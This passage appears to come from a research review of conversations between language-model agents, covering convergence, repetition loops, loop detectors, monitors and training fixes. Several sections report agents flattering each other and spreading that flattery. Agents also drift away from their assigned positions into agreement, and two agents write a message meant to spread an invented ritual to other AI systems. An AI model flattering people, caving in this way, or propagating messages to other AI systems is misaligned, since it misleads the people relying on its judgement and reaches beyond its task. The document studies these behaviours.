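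For four of the eight models (Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5), this number is below 1, meaning that Gemini's final messages were closer to the centre of each model's region than the model's own messages were. The scores therefore don't show that every model has a region to itself, though Gemini's messages might still form a tight cluster inside a wider region. Silhouette scores also show only modest separation. They run from −1 to 1 and are high when items sit closer to their own group than to the next. The score was 0.07 when the researchers grouped the final messages by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic, so the model predicts the ending only slightly better than the topic does.

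### When two models meet

Ko and Geiping then paired the models with each other. They ran 17 pairings among seven models, one of them twice, on the same 20 topics. For each topic they compared the last message a model wrote in the mixed debate with the last message it wrote against its own copy. If s_A and s_B are the embeddings of the two self-play endings, and m_A and m_B those of the mixed endings, the pair contraction is

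1 − ‖m_A − m_B‖ / ‖s_A − s_B‖

A value of 0% means the models ended as far apart as they did separately, and 100% means they ended at the same point. Partnerward pull measures how far a model moved along the straight line from its self-play ending to its partner's. A model's dominance is its partner's partnerward pull minus its own.

Suppose that in self-play A ends at 0 on a line and B ends at 10. In the mixed debate, A ends at 1 and B at 6. The distance falls from 10 to 5, so the contraction is 50%. The pull on A is 0.1 and the pull on B is 0.4, which gives A a dominance of 0.3. If each had moved 2.5 towards the other, the contraction would again be 50%, but neither would dominate.

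The average contraction was 23.6%, with large differences between pairs:

| Pair | Contraction | Dominant model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini (0.36) |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.7% | GPT-4o mini (0.25) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.6% | Claude Haiku (0.48) |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.2% | Claude Haiku (0.51) |
| Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.9% | Neither clearly |
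| Nemotron and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | Claude Haiku (0.54) |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.3% | Gemini (0.33) |

For four of the 17 pairings, the 95% interval for contraction includes zero. When Ko and Geiping averaged over topics before measuring distances, the mean contraction rose to 44.0%, and a different model came out as dominant in seven pairings. They rely on the more careful topic-by-topic calculation.

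Some of the contraction would probably appear even if neither model changed its habits, because the two mixed endings come from the same debate, where both agents have been discussing the same examples, while the two self-play endings come from separate debates. Measuring how much closer two copies of one model end in a shared debate than in separate ones would provide a baseline.

Pull is even harder to interpret. If three messages are all equally different from one another, they form an equilateral triangle, so the third lies halfway along the line between the other two and 0.87 of the line's length off to the side. A model whose endings vary a lot from one debate to the next could therefore have a pull of nearly 0.5 without any influence from its partner. The measured values aren't far from this. The average sideways distance was 0.82, and the models' average pulls ranged from 0.27 to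 0.67. Ko and Geiping compared the sideways distance with a baseline of self-play endings on other topics and found it only 9% larger, but they give no baseline for pull.

A pull above 0.5 is better evidence that a partner moved the model, because it means the message ended closer to the partner's usual ending than to the model's own. GPT-4.1 nano (0.67) and Nemotron (0.59) were clearly above 0.5. Claude Haiku had the lowest pull, 0.27, so its partners may have hardly moved it.

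Random variation doesn't seem to be the main reason for the ranking, although it could make a model with erratic endings look easy to pull. Gemini's endings varied least from topic to topic, yet its pull was 0.54, while Haiku had four times the variance and the lowest pull. Variation between topics is only a rough stand-in for variation between repeated runs. The asymmetry is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

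The two extreme models also debated different numbers of partners. GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, a model from the same developer, so the evidence that it is easily led comes from a single pairing. Haiku debated five partners and clearly dominated four of them. Its result against the fifth, Qwen, is within the margin of error, although Ko and Geiping write that it dominated all five.

One agent can influence another without the two becoming much more alike. Nemotron moved a long way towards Haiku's usual ending, but the two finished almost as far apart as they had been in self-play. Adding a second model for variety might therefore keep the two agents distinguishable while one model still sets the style of the whole conversation.

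### Habits that pass between models

To find out which traits the models picked up from each other, Ko and Geiping had the language model GPT-OSS-20B rate every message for traits such as flattery and agreement. They measured a model's influence on its partner as the partner's average rating in mixed debates minus the partner's average in self-play. This avoids the problems with distances, but it depends on one model's ratings.

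In self-play debates, remarks about the conversation itself had a weight of 0.33 for Claude Haiku, compared with 0.12 for Qwen, the next highest. Other models also made more of these remarks with Haiku than with their own copies, and no other partner increased them as much. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests, the conversation itself was also the main subject in about half of the conversations that two instances of Haiku 4.5 had without a debate topic.

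Flattery also spread between agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 increased it most in their partners. A developer who pairs one of these with a reserved model to reduce praise could instead make the reserved model praise more. The feedback model does not account for this because it gives each agent a fixed gain, while in these debates a partner could change how an agent behaved.

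The debates also became friendlier. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last three, even though most agents had instructions to take opposite sides. The share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. Ko and Geiping report these figures for all their conversations combined, so we can't tell from them whether mixing models slowed the trend.

After each turn, the agents rated in a questionnaire how strongly they agreed with statements about the topic. In mixed debates, GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended towards neutral answers whichever side they were given, and some GPT agents that were supposed to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok kept a strong position throughout, and in self-play it had also been the least agreeable model and the one that rebutted most. Including one argumentative model may therefore do more to sustain disagreement than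 pairing two different models. But an agent that never changes its position isn't necessarily responding to reasons, and its partner may simply give way.

### Breaking off an escalation

A model that habitually interrupts would be a more useful partner than one that is merely different. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes two conversations that ended very differently. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 talked to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They started by discussing the nature of language models, then praised and expanded each other's metaphors. They became "cosmic comedians" and told each other that the universe was giggling at its own reflection.

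The other conversation was between two instances of Sonnet 4.5. For seven messages it seemed to be going the same way. In the eighth, one agent wrote that there was "something almost too comfortable" about their commentary and proposed writing a story that wasn't about themselves. The story they wrote was about two damaged intelligences trying to remember what they had lost. When the experimenter generated the eighth message twice more, the agents ended up writing together both times.

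The mixed pair escalated here, and the pair of copies broke the pattern. This counts against the idea that mixing models is enough to keep agents apart, but it is weak evidence about mixing in general, because the models, the openings and the instructions all differed. The two repeats also shared the first seven messages with the original, so they show only that Sonnet 4.5 tends to change course at that point in that conversation. The change also didn't last. Once the story was done, the agents thanked each other at length and ended by exchanging single dots and empty messages.

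When only one of two agents tends to interrupt repetition, the loop can continue, because an interruption works only if the other agent follows it with something new. In one conversation in the February catalogue, Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", swore vows to it and wrote a message meant to spread it to other AI systems. Sonnet then warned that they were repeating their own outputs and suggested ending the exchange. Grok agreed, but in the same ceremonial language, and the two finished with identical lines about synchroil resting.

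Compression ratios could show whether mixing models reduces repetition only if they came from equal lengths of plain message text. One reader of the catalogue compressed its saved files instead. Six files of mixed conversations had ratios between 3.2 and 3.8, while nearly all of the self-play files had ratios between 9 and 57. A self-play file covers five openings. If a mixed file covers fewer, it contains less text and less repeated formatting, and both would lower its ratio. No file has a ratio between 3.8 and 9, which also suggests that the files were put together differently, because ratios for such varied models should overlap more. The file for Sonnet and Grok has a ratio of only 3.3, although the two models finished on identical lines.

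### Different models with the same ideas

Models with different styles may still propose the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often wrote very similar answers, sometimes with long identical passages. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. They reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

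Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 list what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors. In answers from 43 models that the original team shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. So there was one dominant idea and many rare ones.

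Choosing two models does less to keep agents apart when one idea dominates the answers than when two do. If 80.5% of answers about time contain a river, two answers drawn at random will both contain one about 65% of the time. With two equally common ideas, they would share an idea only half the time. However, answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other requests probably produce less overlap.

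The evidence for similarity in general is also weaker than it first appeared. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which had a typical similarity of only 0.11. Any two answers to the same request share a subject and format, so they will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of paired answers that gave different ideas for the same request. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence under the fairer comparison. Neither team compared the models with people answering the same requests.

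Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The models could already produce the rare metaphors, so asking for a less obvious idea might increase variety as much as adding a second model. But these results came from single answers, and Kong and colleagues found no reliable gain from prompts in long conversations.

### Different mistakes, or just a stronger partner

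Two models can both compare time to a river without either being wrong. For tasks with a right answer, what matters is whether they make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose model A answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and model B answers 70. The same two scores can hide very different overlaps:

| Questions out of 100 | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
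| Only A right | 24 | 15 |
| Only B right | 14 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |

If the agents can only choose between their two first answers, shared mistakes lower the best possible score and make it easier to score below A alone. The best possible score is 94 with independent mistakes and 85 with mostly shared ones. To match the 80 that A gets alone, the pair has to settle 24 of its 38 disagreements correctly in the first case (63%) and 15 of its 20 in the second (75%). Tossing a coin gives 75 points on average in both cases, which is the average of the two models' scores.

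Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that debates between models of different ability don't always meet that standard. Yao and colleagues' results on everyday reasoning questions allow a more direct comparison. Without a judge, Qwen3 paired with Llama 3.3 did worse than two copies of Qwen3, and both pairs did worse than Qwen3 alone.

With a judge, the mixed pair scored a point higher than Qwen3 alone, but two copies of Qwen3 with a judge scored slightly higher still. The gain therefore came from the judge, and mixing models added nothing here. The result covers one pair of models and one set of questions, and a pair whose mistakes overlap less might do better.

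The opposite error is to credit diversity for a gain that comes from adding a stronger model. If a model that scores 70% is paired with one that scores 90%, and together they score 82%, the first model's developer sees a gain of 12 points, but using the stronger model alone would have gained 20. A fair test compares the mixed group with a group of copies of its best member, using the same number of messages, judge and total cost. It should also give the best model several separate attempts on its own, because a second attempt can fix a mistake without a partner.

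Researchers could find out where a gain came from by looking at individual questions. They could pick out those that the stronger model gets wrong in repeated attempts and the weaker one gets right, then count how often the group ends up with the right answer. They would also need to count the questions on which the stronger model was right but switched to the weaker one's wrong answer. If the first count is larger, the weaker model has contributed something that more copies of the stronger one could not.

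## Outside information, loop detectors and interruption

Agents whose roles or models have been changed still respond only to each other's messages. A developer can instead give them information from outside the conversation, or use software to detect loops and interrupt them.

### What more talk can't add

Suppose two agents working for a library disagree about how busy it was last Saturday morning, and neither has the visitor counts. They can argue for a hundred messages, but none of those messages depends on the real number, so they can only get closer to it by luck. A reading from the door counter would settle the question.

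The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, makes this precise. Let X be a fact, M₁ a message that depends on it and M₂ a later message. If M₂ depends on X only through M₁, then

I(X; M₂) ≤ I(X; M₁)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. Suppose the morning was equally likely to be busy or quiet, so there is one bit to learn. A message that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits. If an agent relays it correctly 90% of the time, the new message is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. After another such step, the figures are 76% and 0.20 bits. A careful agent can avoid the loss, but no rewording can raise the amount above 0.53 bits.

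In a conversation with full history, the original message stays in the context, so the transcript as a whole loses no information. Under the same condition, each new message adds zero bits about X to the transcript.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the inequality to debates in which each round depends only on the one before. Information about the original evidence can then fall from round to round but can't rise on average. The condition fails if the agents reread the evidence in every round. It also fails if the model learned about X in training, because a later message can then contain information about X that no earlier message contained.

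Two models may have learned different things. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) states that in a debate with a judge, the debaters' messages must carry information about the answer that the shared question doesn't contain. According to *PACE* (2026), communication cannot add information if the agents have nothing beyond the same input.

That result applies to an ideal reader that extracts everything its input implies, which real models don't do. If the agents have 40 staff hours and want to open for six eight-hour days, they are eight hours short. Calculating the shortfall from those figures adds no information in the formal sense, but an agent still has to do it. Much of mathematics and programming consists of such steps, so agents in a closed loop can make real progress in both fields.

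*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a claim that debate doesn't change the expected share of right answers when every agent gets the same input. But the proof of that claim assumes that agents revise their beliefs in a particular way, which real agents may not do.

The inequality doesn't predict repetition. Agents could write a new fairy tale every turn without learning anything about Saturday's visitors, and agents that receive a new visitor count every minute could still repeat the same thanks after each one.

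### What each kind of input can correct

| Input | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | A program or plan that fails a stated requirement | The test may check the wrong thing |
| Tool output | A wrong sum, price or booking | Repeating the call often returns the same answer |
| Retrieved document | A fact the model lacks or misremembers | The document may be wrong or irrelevant |
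| Human reply | A misunderstood goal, or work that should have ended | People are slow and make mistakes |
| Random text | Nothing about the task | It may start a digression |

Random text is useful mainly as a comparison. It is new to the agents but contains no information about X, and it did not reliably increase variety in Kong and colleagues' experiment.

Agents can treat copied documents as independent evidence, as they already do when they copy one another. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) took the passages that research agents had retrieved and grouped them by content. The groups that the agents used were larger on average than those they ignored. For Gemini, the averages were 4.0 and 2.5 passages. A claim repeated on five websites that copied one another may therefore influence the agents more than a single original report does.

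Agents also have to pass on what they receive. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites a test of 15 models in which groups with the relevant facts split among their members were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. In one *PACE* test, a group needed ten separate disclosures to combine its evidence, and it made all ten in only 6% of cases. Even if agents made each disclosure 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would make all ten only 35% of the time. Having the program put an important result into every agent's context is safer than relying on one agent to mention it.

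### Experiments with added information

Few experiments add real outside information to a conversation between agents and measure both repetition and accuracy. At the end of 2025, Maiti and colleagues listed outside intervention as an unexplored direction for their looping models. The available experiments each cover part of the question.

Shin tested debates about scientific claims and general factual claims. A language model split each response into separate statements, and a support score measured how well the supplied evidence backed them. In one form of debate, accuracy stayed at 88% of its level without debate, while the support score fell by 43%. When Shin replaced the arguing with questions about the evidence and supplied the evidence again, the support score returned to 98% of its level without debate.

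Supplying the evidence again may therefore have repaired the damage, but it did not make the responses better supported than those produced without debate. The format also changed, so the evidence may not account for the whole improvement. Human raters hardly agreed on how faithful the responses were to the evidence, so their ratings are not a firm standard for checking the automatic score. Agents could also repeat one well-supported sentence indefinitely, so better support does not necessarily mean less repetition.

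In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) measured something closer to repetition, but in a single model revising its own answer. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks, with 144 sequences of ten drafts each. Half the sequences included one outside check at the third draft, such as a calculation or the verification of a fact.

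Without a check, the edit distance between consecutive drafts fell from 0.193 early on to 0.087 by the sixth and seventh drafts. With one, it rose 28%, from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after. But a draft has to change to include a new result, so this rise doesn't show that the answer improved. The instructions also told the model to add no new information except at the check, which probably caused part of the decline. Accuracy on arithmetic and code didn't improve without a check, and DeVilling gives no comparable accuracy figure for the sequences with one.

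*LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning* (2026) uses two agents, one playing a user and the other an assistant, and credits real-world data from outside tools with making their dialogues more diverse. However, the user agent also had memories from realistic scenarios and a planned sequence of actions, so it is unclear how much the data contributed.

A better experiment would interrupt library agents every ten messages with one of two texts of equal length, either the real visitor counts or an irrelevant passage. An equal drop in repetition with both texts would show that the interruption caused it, and a better final plan with only the counts would show that the information helped. Anthropic's shop agents drifted overnight even though they had sales figures, so neither text is guaranteed to keep agents on their task.

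### How a running detector works

A developer can also leave the conversation alone until it starts to loop. A detector needs four steps:

1. Compare each new message with several recent ones. Comparing it with only the last one misses two agents that alternate between fixed lines.
2. Raise an alarm after several close matches in a row, as in the rule that Maiti and colleagues applied to finished conversations.
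3. Check whether the task has advanced since the matches began.
4. If it hasn't, change something: add information, give new instructions or end the conversation.

The simplest comparison looks for identical text, but small changes can defeat it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a looping list in which each line had a new number and a slightly different ending. The detector for exact cycles missed the loop, but a second detector, which looks for repeated phrases, caught the wording that stayed the same from line to line.

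Comparing embeddings can also catch repetition that has been reworded. The system in *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026) checks a response before sending it, and changes it or cuts it off if its cosine similarity to recent responses exceeds 0.9. A fixed cutoff is risky because similarity depends on the embedding model, the subject and the length of the messages. In DeVilling's data, 9 of 24 GPT-4o mini sequences counted as stuck when the cutoff for average change was 0.05, but 4 did when it was 0.02.

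For tool calls, the program can check for progress exactly. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a call as looping only if an earlier call had the same arguments and returned the same result, so checking a queue twice is not a loop if the queue has changed. About 30% of their untrained agent's repeated calls returned something new, and a detector that compared only the calls would have flagged all of these as loops. Conversations need a substitute for this check, such as a list of requirements that the program compares with the current plan.

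*RADAgent* (2026) describes a loop detector used in a system that runs genetic sequencing software. The system's model tended to repeat a tool call after it had finished the job. When the program detected this, it prompted the model to write a summary. It did so 14 times in six sessions and stopped the loop 12 times. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 60% to 96%. These loops also occurred at the end of a job, when a summary was the right next step, and agents stuck in the middle of a problem need a different intervention.

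Agents can treat a reminder as one more message to answer, as they did with Ratliff's requests to stop. The program therefore also needs a limit it can enforce by itself. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) confirmed 68 endless loops in the code of 6,549 agent projects, and none of the repeated paths had a firm limit.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose that in a healthy conversation, 10% of comparisons happen to fall below the cutoff for distance. If they do so independently, the chance of three in a row is

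0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

In 100 turns there are nearly 100 places where such a run could start, so it happens about 0.1 times on average.

Real messages aren't independent. Agents that are checking a list of opening hours will write several similar messages together. Suppose that 10% of comparisons are still close overall, but after one close match the next is close half the time. The chance of three in a row is then

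0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

This gives 2.5 cases per 100 turns, or 25 times as many. Some of these cases overlap because four close matches in a row contain two sets of three. Counting each unbroken run once leaves about 1.25 false alarms per 100 turns.

In this example, about 70% of healthy 100-turn conversations would have at least one false alarm. If 100 conversations out of 1,000 really loop and the detector catches 90 of them, it will also flag about 630 healthy ones, so only one flagged conversation in eight is a real loop. Waiting for five close matches would cut false alarms to a quarter but let each real loop run for two more messages.

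How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the program does next. Running a test or checking the list of requirements does little harm. Ending the conversation may cut off a useful discussion, so the program should require stronger evidence before doing so. A developer should set the cutoff using healthy conversations about the same kind of task, then measure false alarms on other healthy conversations, because a cutoff usually produces fewer false alarms on the conversations used to choose it.

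### Removing the repeated text from memory

*LoopGuard*, by Xu and colleagues, intervenes while a model is writing a single text. The model stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Once the text loops, the cache fills with copies, which *LoopGuard* removes.

Their program checks the latest 256 tokens for three signs: fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct, the text compresses to less than 12% of its size, or the model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for at least six tokens in a row. Any two signs trigger a warning, but the program acts only if a further check shows that the repetition persists. It then deletes the repeated tail from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which hold the start of the instructions, along with a sparse sample of older text and the recent text that wasn't part of the loop.

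The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, on prompts designed to cause loops. The models always chose the most probable token. *LoopGuard* reduced the share of texts that looped from 93.5–100% with an ordinary cache to 1.3–2.7%. It also cut the average length from roughly 2,400–2,500 tokens, close to the limit of 2,500, to 1,326–1,457. It usually intervened three to five times per text.

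The timing of the deletions also mattered. A version that pruned the cache throughout intervened 12.5 times per text, and 79.8% of its texts still looped. In a version that relied only on the model's confidence, 35.4% of texts still looped, perhaps because a model can also be confident when it writes in a standard format.

The size of the improvement partly reflects how Xu and colleagues define a loop. A text counts only if it has few distinct tokens, compresses well and runs almost to the length limit, so a text that ends early can't count. The first two tests use the same cutoffs that trigger the program. Still, the texts did become much less repetitive, as the share of distinct tokens rose from at most 12% to about 50%. Performance on a separate question-answering test did not suffer, with a score of 53.61 against 50.49 for the ordinary cache.

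The researchers' analysis suggests that the added computation should be small because the monitoring is simple and deletion is rare. But developers need access to the model's cache, which online services normally don't provide. All the tests involved one model writing alone. The researchers also warn that *LoopGuard* may miss ideas repeated in new words, so it can't be expected to prevent semantic collapse.

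### A second model that watches

A monitor that checks the meaning of the text could catch what *LoopGuard* misses. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, tested two versions of such a monitor on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model that worked through problems alone in six steps. One version called the same model again after every second step to classify the work in the three latest steps as looping, drifting, stuck or on track, and to write advice if necessary. This added about 11% to the running time.

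The other version used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state as it writes. The probe needed no extra model call, and the researchers measured no added time. They trained it on the language-model monitor's labels, so it learned to imitate that monitor's judgments, including any mistakes. The best probe was trained on 35 examples, ten of which showed trouble.

In the first test, on the paradox of a sentence that calls itself false, the language-model monitor cut the word overlap between neighbouring steps by 52–62% in two sessions. In a larger test with six problems and three runs of each, its average effect on repetition was almost exactly zero. The probe reduced repetition by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, but its effect varied so much between the six problems that the result could be due to chance.

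Khan and Khan conclude that monitoring helps most on problems prone to loops. They report that the language-model monitor improved quality by an average of 0.37 standard deviations on the two loop-prone problems, but their separate results for those problems, +0.71 and −0.82, average −0.06. The model also graded its own work. In several runs the monitor never intervened, yet quality matched or exceeded that of runs without a monitor, as one would expect if much of the difference were noise. The study shows that such monitoring can add little overhead, but it does not yet show that the monitoring works.

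Liang and colleagues had better results with a program that used an agent's internal states to decide when the agent should reason for longer. The success rate in their airline and shop tests rose from 24.1% to 39.6%, and token use fell by 11.2%. The program tracked how far the model's state changed direction from turn to turn, and whether the states were spreading out or contracting. In failed conversations, the states reversed direction more and spread out less, although the difference in spread was not statistically significant in the airline tests. The program controlled only the agent, not the model playing the customer, and the reported gain is in completed tasks, not reduced repetition.

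### A controller that steers two agents

In *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) aimed to steer both sides of a conversation. One agent represented a financial company's website and tried to get a visitor to contact an adviser. The other played the visitor as one of six characters and reported its resistance after each message.

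The system included a PID controller, the kind of feedback mechanism that keeps a car at a set speed. At each turn it takes the error e, the target resistance minus the reported resistance, and calculates

u(t) = K₁ e(t) + K₂ Σe + K₃ (e(t) − e(t−1))

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. In the researchers' example, the target is 0.15 and the visitor has reported resistance of 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49. The current error is −0.34, the accumulated error is −1.46 and the last change is 0.01. With weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.5, the output is about −0.63. Nearly half of it comes from the accumulated error, because resistance has barely moved.

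The output limits the score that the visitor agent may report next, but doesn't change what the website agent writes. Under the published rules, a score that is falling or rising can't reverse direction, which reinforces the trend instead of correcting it. A stagnant score, as in the example, may only stay the same or go up.

The researchers tested different versions of the system in 60,425 simulations. In the best version, 78.1% of visitors chose to contact an adviser and ended with low resistance, compared with 46.1% when a language model worked from a prompt alone. But the controller limits the reported resistance score, which also determines whether a contact counts. The full system also chose among four sales approaches to suit each visitor. The researchers compared two factors and attribute 97% of the variance between them to the version of this selection method. They didn't test the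 controller alone, so its contribution is unknown.

With the system, however, the contact rate for bereaved visitors fell from 90.1% to 65.6%. Liss and colleagues suggest that a sales strategy interfered with simple empathy.

One component handles stalled conversations by switching to another sales approach or ending the exchange if resistance stays unchanged for at least three turns. This resembles a loop detector, but it tracks the resistance score instead of the text, and the study reports no measure of repetition. Real visitors would not normally supply such a score after every message, so using the system with them would require estimating it.

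### Training an agent on its own recoveries

A loop detector that blocks repeated tool calls may not reduce how often an agent attempts them. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B a program that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. The agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the program (69.8%).

Their own method, DeLoop, trains the agent to make a different choice. The researchers let the agent work through tasks and collected every call that repeated an earlier call and returned the same result. They paired each repeated call, as the rejected action, with the first later action that was different and did not loop, as the preferred one. For example, an agent counting clusters of servers kept searching from the same place before it marked the server it had found. The training pair taught it to mark the server at the point where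 it had searched again.

For each pair, training lowers the loss

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the recovery, y⁻ is the repeated action, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the recovery becomes more probable relative to the repeat, compared with the original model. No person or other model has to label the pairs.

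The main test used 300 new tasks from CodeGym, in which an agent solves problems through tool calls. To save space, the agent summarised its history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Training | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Recoveries alone | 37.7% | 21.3% | not given |
| Penalty for looping actions | 15.0% | 24.7% | not given |
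| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Training the agent on recoveries alone left far more loops than also showing it what to avoid. DeLoop also cut tokens per task by 47%. It first requires a training run on 8,000 pairs, so developers can use it only with models whose weights they can change.

The 8-billion-parameter agent solved hardly any more tasks, even though its loops almost disappeared. This suggests that many loops resulted from the model being stuck on a problem it couldn't solve anyway. On average, the untrained models failed in 59.5% of runs with loops and 33.4% of runs without them, but difficult tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. Larger models gained more. Qwen3 32B solved 44.8% of tasks, up from 37.7%, so at least some of its loops seem to have been keeping it from solving tasks.

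A version with extra training data also looped less in four other environments, though success fell in two of them. In ScienceWorld, the share of tasks with loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. DeLoop counts any different, non-looping action as a recovery, whether or not it helps.

All these agents worked alone. A developer could train conversing agents the same way, by rejecting a repeated thank-you and preferring the first later message that added a fact or ended the exchange. The developer would need a reliable way to recognise repeated messages that add nothing, and these are much easier to recognise in tool calls than in conversation.

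### Deleting history

*LoopGuard* reduced loops by deleting text, but Chen and colleagues found more loops when agents had less of their history. With the full history, the untrained Qwen3 8B agent looped on 29.0% of tasks. Summarising at 4,096 tokens raised this to 57.3%, and summarising at 2,048 raised it to 64.7%. Cutting off old text without a summary led to loops on 65.3% of tasks and reduced the share solved from 31.7% to 18.0%. The agent also used more tokens per task, 34,800 compared with 24,300 with the full history, perhaps because it had to redo so much work.

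Another experiment shows why this happens. The researchers made two versions of each of 300 histories, one with the latest tool call and its result and one without. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time when it could see the record and 48.8% of the time when it couldn't.

The two findings are compatible because the programs deleted different things. *LoopGuard* removes repeated text that the model is likely to copy again, while ordinary trimming may remove the only evidence that a step is complete. Suppose the library agents worked out early on that six days would need 48 staff hours, then exchanged twenty compliments. Deleting nineteen of the compliments would remove the loop without losing anything. If a program instead kept only the latest ten messages, it would delete the staff-hours calculation, and the agents might propose six days again.

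A summary can go wrong in the same way, especially if the model that writes it is already in the loop. It may record that the agents "agree on a wonderful plan" but leave out the hours they spent agreeing. Even a better record doesn't always prevent loops. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents still looped on 52.0–62.7% of tasks when their summaries included an explicit list of past actions, and in a quarter of the runs with summaries the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

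Giving agents less history doesn't reliably make their conversations more varied either. When Kong and colleagues removed their agents' long-term memory, the agents used a wider range of words, but separate runs became more alike in meaning.

A program that restarts a looping conversation can reduce the risk by building the new context from saved parts: the instructions, the requirements, the best plan so far, the results of checks and the options already ruled out. It can leave out the repeated messages but store the full transcript elsewhere, so an agent can look up a missing detail. Logging each deletion helps developers trace later mistakes. *RADAgent* recorded 24 deletions in 267 runs, 22 of them from a single step. Its developers therefore know where to look first if a fact goes missing.
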